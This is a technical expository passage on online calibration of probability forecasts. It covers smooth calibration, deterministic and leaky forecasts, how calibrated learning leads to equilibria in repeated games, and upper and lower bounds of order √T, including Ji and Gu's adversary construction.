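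Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues point out in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) that smoothly calibrated forecasts can do much worse under a proper score than the same forecasts after relabelling. Ordinary calibration rules this out. Foster and Hart (2021) defend smooth calibration on the grounds that people near a threshold are almost indifferent between the two actions and could switch gradually. Suppose someone's probability of taking an umbrella rises slowly from 0 at a forecast of 25% to 1 at 35%. They would behave almost identically at 29.99% and 30.01%, and would lose little by treating all 300 days as 30% days. Smooth calibration is therefore adequate for users who respond gradually, but not for those with a sharp threshold.

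### Deterministic forecasts

Dawid's adversary defeats every deterministic forecaster under the ordinary score but is easy to beat under a smooth one. In Foster and Hart's example, the forecaster alternates between 50.01% and 49.99%, so the errors on dry and wet days offset each other.

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster showed in 2004 that a deterministic forecaster can satisfy a similar criterion, which they called weak calibration, against every adversary. Foster and Hart give a much shorter proof in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* by hedging with overlapping bins.

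Suppose the bins are centred at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and a forecast between two centres counts partly towards each, in proportion to how close it is. A forecast of 36.7% counts one third towards the 30% bin and two thirds towards the 40% bin. Let the gaps again be +2 at 30% and −1 at 40%. The randomised forecaster from the section on Foster and Vohra drew 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. The deterministic forecaster announces the average, 36.7%.

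The day's miss, y_t − p_t, then adds a third of itself to the first gap and two thirds to the second. The sum of the squared gaps changes by

2(y_t − p_t) × (1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1) + (y_t − p_t)² × (1/9 + 4/9).

The first term is zero whether or not it rains, and the second is less than 1. The limit on the growth here holds with certainty, rather than only on average as it did with randomisation, and the spacing of the grid adds no remainder.

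To find such a forecast every day, let h(p) be the average of the gaps, weighted by how much a forecast of p counts towards each bin. If h(0) is zero or negative, the forecaster can announce 0%, because the miss then can't be negative and so can't make matters worse. If h(1) is zero or positive, announcing 100% is safe for the same reason. Otherwise h is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since h is continuous, it is zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster announces that value.

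With more than two outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather, the forecaster needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead. It states that every continuous function from a set such as a solid triangle to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. This makes the calculation harder, because computer scientists believe that no fast method finds fixed points in general, whereas fast linear programming methods can find the minimax strategies used for ordinary calibration.

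A deterministic forecaster of this kind can also yield forecasts that are calibrated in the ordinary sense, up to any chosen error. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes a construction by Kakade and Foster that does this by replacing each forecast with a random draw from an arbitrarily small neighbourhood around it.

### Forecasts that people hear in advance

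A deterministic forecaster has no random draw to keep secret, so its smooth calibration guarantee still holds if it publishes each forecast before the outcome is decided. Foster and Hart call such forecasts leaky.

This is useful when people react to the forecast. For example, a forecast that a road will be congested may keep drivers away. Suppose the chance of congestion is 90% after a forecast of 0% and falls linearly to 40% after a forecast of 100%. A forecast of p leads to congestion with probability 0.9 − 0.5p, which equals p only at 60%. A smoothly calibrated forecaster must end up announcing about 60% most of the time, because any other forecast would lead to a different frequency. The forecaster doesn't need to know how drivers react. Foster and Hart show more generally that leaky forecasts can be used to find approximate fixed points of any continuous reaction, which is another reason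 to expect the calculation to be hard when there are many outcomes.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

In a repeated game, each player can forecast the others' actions and choose a best reply to that forecast. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) proves that if two players do this with calibrated forecasts, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

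A correlated equilibrium is like a traffic light. The light shows one driver green and the other red, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. More generally, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own action. No player can gain by doing something else if the others do as they are told.

The proof starts with all the rounds in which a player chose some action x. In each of them, x was a best reply to the forecast. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of the opponent's actions in these rounds are close to the average forecast. An action that is a best reply to several forecasts is also a best reply to their average. The player therefore couldn't have gained by replacing x with another action in all these rounds, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

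The players also have to break ties in a fixed way. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players always forecast 50%, every action is a best reply. They could then both show heads on even rounds and tails on odd rounds. Both would be perfectly calibrated, but the same player would win every time.

A Nash equilibrium is more demanding. The players choose independently, possibly at random, and each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Foster and Vohra show that in almost every game, calibrated forecasts can lead to any correlated equilibrium, so calibration alone doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

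Deterministic forecasts do lead to approximate Nash play. In Foster and Hart's version, all the players use the same deterministic procedure, which forecasts the probabilities of every player's actions. Each player then chooses an approximate best reply that changes continuously with the forecast. If c is the forecast, write β(c) for the combination of strategies that the players choose in response. The argument has three steps:

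1. The actions come from draws with the probabilities β(c), so over many rounds their frequencies are close to β(c).
2. By smooth calibration, the frequencies are also close to the forecasts. In most rounds, therefore, c is close to β(c).
3. Each player's strategy in β(c) is an approximate best reply to the others' strategies in c. Since c and β(c) are close, it is also an approximate best reply to the strategies that the others actually use.

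The share of rounds in which the players play an approximate Nash equilibrium goes to 100%. This result is about most individual rounds, whereas the one for correlated equilibria is only about the average over time. It depends on leaky forecasts because the players see the forecast before choosing their actions. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs, but they must all use the same forecast. The theorem gives no bound on the number of rounds needed.

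### Why √T is possible

The overlapping bins give smooth calibration at a rate of about T^(2/3), by the same trade-off between coarse and fine grids as in Hart's proof. Qiao and Zheng derive this rate from Kakade and Foster's work and improve it to √T.

The proof starts, as Hart's did, with a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy and announces the true chance of rain. Random variation then produces gaps that add up to about √(mT) over m bins. Ordinary calibration counts all of these gaps in full. A Lipschitz test function, however, can change by only about 1/m from one bin to the next, so it can't match the gaps' random signs. A resolution of m bins therefore adds only about √(mT)/m = √(T/m) to the error. Doubling m repeatedly gives contributions of √T, √(T/2), √(T/4) and so on, which add up to less than 3.5√T, ignoring constants. By the minimax theorem, some forecaster achieves this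 rate without knowing the strategy.

This is below the lower bound of T^0.54389 for calerr(T), so smooth calibration is provably easier.

### A forecaster that is almost one step ahead

Qiao and Zheng's proof, like Hart's, doesn't provide a usable procedure. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives one that is deterministic and very simple.

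They first imagine a forecaster who can cheat slightly. The permitted forecasts are 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. Each morning, the forecaster picks two neighbouring values, the lower with a gap of zero or more and the upper with a gap of zero or less. Such a pair always exists, for the same reason as in forecast hedging. After seeing the weather, the forecaster announces the upper value if it rained and the lower if it stayed dry.

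Rain raises the gap of the upper bin, which was zero or negative, and a dry day lowers the gap of the lower bin, which was zero or positive. One day changes a gap by at most 1, so every gap stays between −1 and 1. The imaginary forecaster's calibration error is therefore at most m + 1, however long the game lasts.

The real forecaster has to commit before seeing the weather, and does the following each day:

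1. Use the imaginary forecaster's gaps to find the pair for today.
2. Announce either value of the pair.
3. After seeing the weather, work out which value the imaginary forecaster would have announced, and update the gap of that bin.

The real and imaginary forecasts never differ by more than 1/m. Over T days, the real forecasts are therefore within T/m of the imaginary ones, which are themselves within m + 1 of perfect calibration. The calibration distance is at most

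T/m + m + 1,

which is 2√T + 1 when m = √T.

Here are the first eight rounds against Dawid's adversary with m = 10. The forecaster uses the lowest suitable pair and always announces the pair's lower value.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real forecast | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Imaginary forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

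From then on, the real forecasts alternate between 40% before wet days and 50% before dry ones. The ordinary calibration error grows by an average of more than half a unit a day, as it must against this adversary. But changing each 40% to 50% would make the forecasts on these days calibrated, and would move them by an average of only 0.05 a day. Over 100 days, the distance is guaranteed to be at most 21, while the ordinary error is at least 50.

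For a million days, the guarantee is 2,001, so changing the forecasts by an average of 0.2 percentage points would make them perfectly calibrated. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that if T is unknown, restarting with finer grids again preserves the rate.

### Why fair coins don't prove a lower bound

Fair coins force an ordinary calibration error of order √T, but not a smooth calibration error of that order. Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster can keep the expected calibration distance against fair coins to O((log T)^(3/2)).

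This forecaster announces 50% for the first half of the game. After 500,000 days of a million-day game, the number of rainy days typically differs from 250,000 by about 350. Suppose there were 350 too many. The forecaster now announces 50.2%, which is too high by 0.2 points, so the running total of misses falls by 0.002 a day on average. It reaches zero after about 175,000 days. The forecaster then goes back to 50% and repeats the procedure with the remaining days, for at most about 20 stages.

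The first stage leaves a gap of about +350 at 50% and −350 at 50.2%, so the ordinary calibration error is about 700. But a Lipschitz test function can differ by at most 0.002 between these two forecasts, so the pair adds only about 0.7 to the smooth calibration error. Small, deliberate misreports therefore barely affect a smooth score. Qiao and Zheng acknowledge this drawback of the calibration distance, since a forecaster can score better by announcing something other than the known chance of rain.

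Letting the adversary stop early once the running total of misses is large still gives a lower bound of order T^(1/3). The forecaster must therefore keep the total small at all times. Over T^(2/3) days, chance moves the total by about T^(1/3), and to offset this the forecaster must shift each forecast by about T^(−1/3). Each shift adds its square to the error, so the shifts add about 1 over the T^(2/3) days. The game has T^(1/3) periods of this length, so the total error is of order T^(1/3).

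### Ji and Gu's adversary

This left a gap between T^(1/3) and √T, which Ji and Gu closed in November 2026. They proved that an adversary can force every forecaster to have an expected smooth calibration error of at least

(9/155)√T ≈ 0.058√T.

Their adversary makes misreporting expensive by changing the chance of rain. Let Z be the running gap, the sum of all misses y_t − p_t so far, and let r = √T/3. While Z is between −r and r, the chance of rain is

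q = 1/2 + Z/(4r),

which always lies between 25% and 75%. Once Z reaches r, it rains every day until the end, and once Z reaches −r, it stays dry until the end.

The forecaster can respond by announcing the true chance of rain. Z then moves at random and has a good chance of reaching r or −r. After that, the constant weather can only push Z further from zero. The constant test function 1 or −1 then gives an error of at least r, which is of order √T.

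The other response is to push Z back towards zero. If Z is positive, the forecaster has to announce more than q, which is already above 50%, so the high forecasts are too high. If Z is negative, the low forecasts have to be too low. The test function f(p) = 1/2 − p detects this pattern.

For example, let T be a million and Z be 100, so q is 57.5%. If the forecaster announces 57.7%, Z falls by 0.002 a day on average, and the test function gains 0.077 × 0.002 = 0.000154. Against a fair coin, the test function would gain only 0.002² = 0.000004 from the same shift, from 50% to 50.2%, which is almost 40 times less.

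To see that no mixture of the two responses avoids the cost, write d for p_t − q, the amount by which the forecast exceeds the true chance. Before Z reaches a limit, the expected daily changes are

- for Z²: q(1 − q) + d² − 2Zd,
- for the score of f(p) = 1/2 − p: d² + Zd/(4r).

The forecaster wants Zd to be positive to keep Z² small, but this raises the score of the test function. Adding 1/(8r) times the change in Z² to the change in the score makes the Zd terms cancel. What remains is at least q(1 − q)/(8r). Since q is between 25% and 75%, q(1 − q) is at least 3/16, and the combined total grows by at least

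9/(128√T)

a day on average, whatever the forecaster announces.

The combined total is the score plus Z²/(8r), which is at most the score plus |Z|/2. This larger amount is the value given by a single test function, 1 − p if Z is positive and −p if Z is negative. So if the limits are never reached, the smooth calibration error after T days is at least the combined total, which is about 0.07√T.

It remains to allow for games in which Z does reach a limit. Let e be the expected smooth calibration error. Reaching a limit causes an error of at least r, so it happens with probability at most e/r = 3e/√T. The expected number of days before it happens is therefore at least T − 3e√T. Multiplying by the daily growth gives

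e ≥ (9√T − 27e)/128,

and solving for e gives 9√T/155.

The same bound holds if the adversary has to choose the weather for every day before the first day. The test functions in the proof are so simple that replacing each random forecast with its average never increases the error measured with them. The adversary can therefore simulate the game in advance against the forecaster's average forecasts. This wouldn't work for ordinary calibration, where the forecaster has to randomise.

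Ji and Gu write that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra partly developed the proof's ideas under their guidance, and that they verified the details themselves.

Since the smooth calibration error is at most twice the calibration distance, the expected distance must be at least (9/310)√T against this adversary. Together with the guarantee of 2√T + 1, this shows that the optimal rate is √T for both measures, but it doesn't determine the constant. For a million days, the lower bound on the distance is 29 and the guarantee is 2,001.
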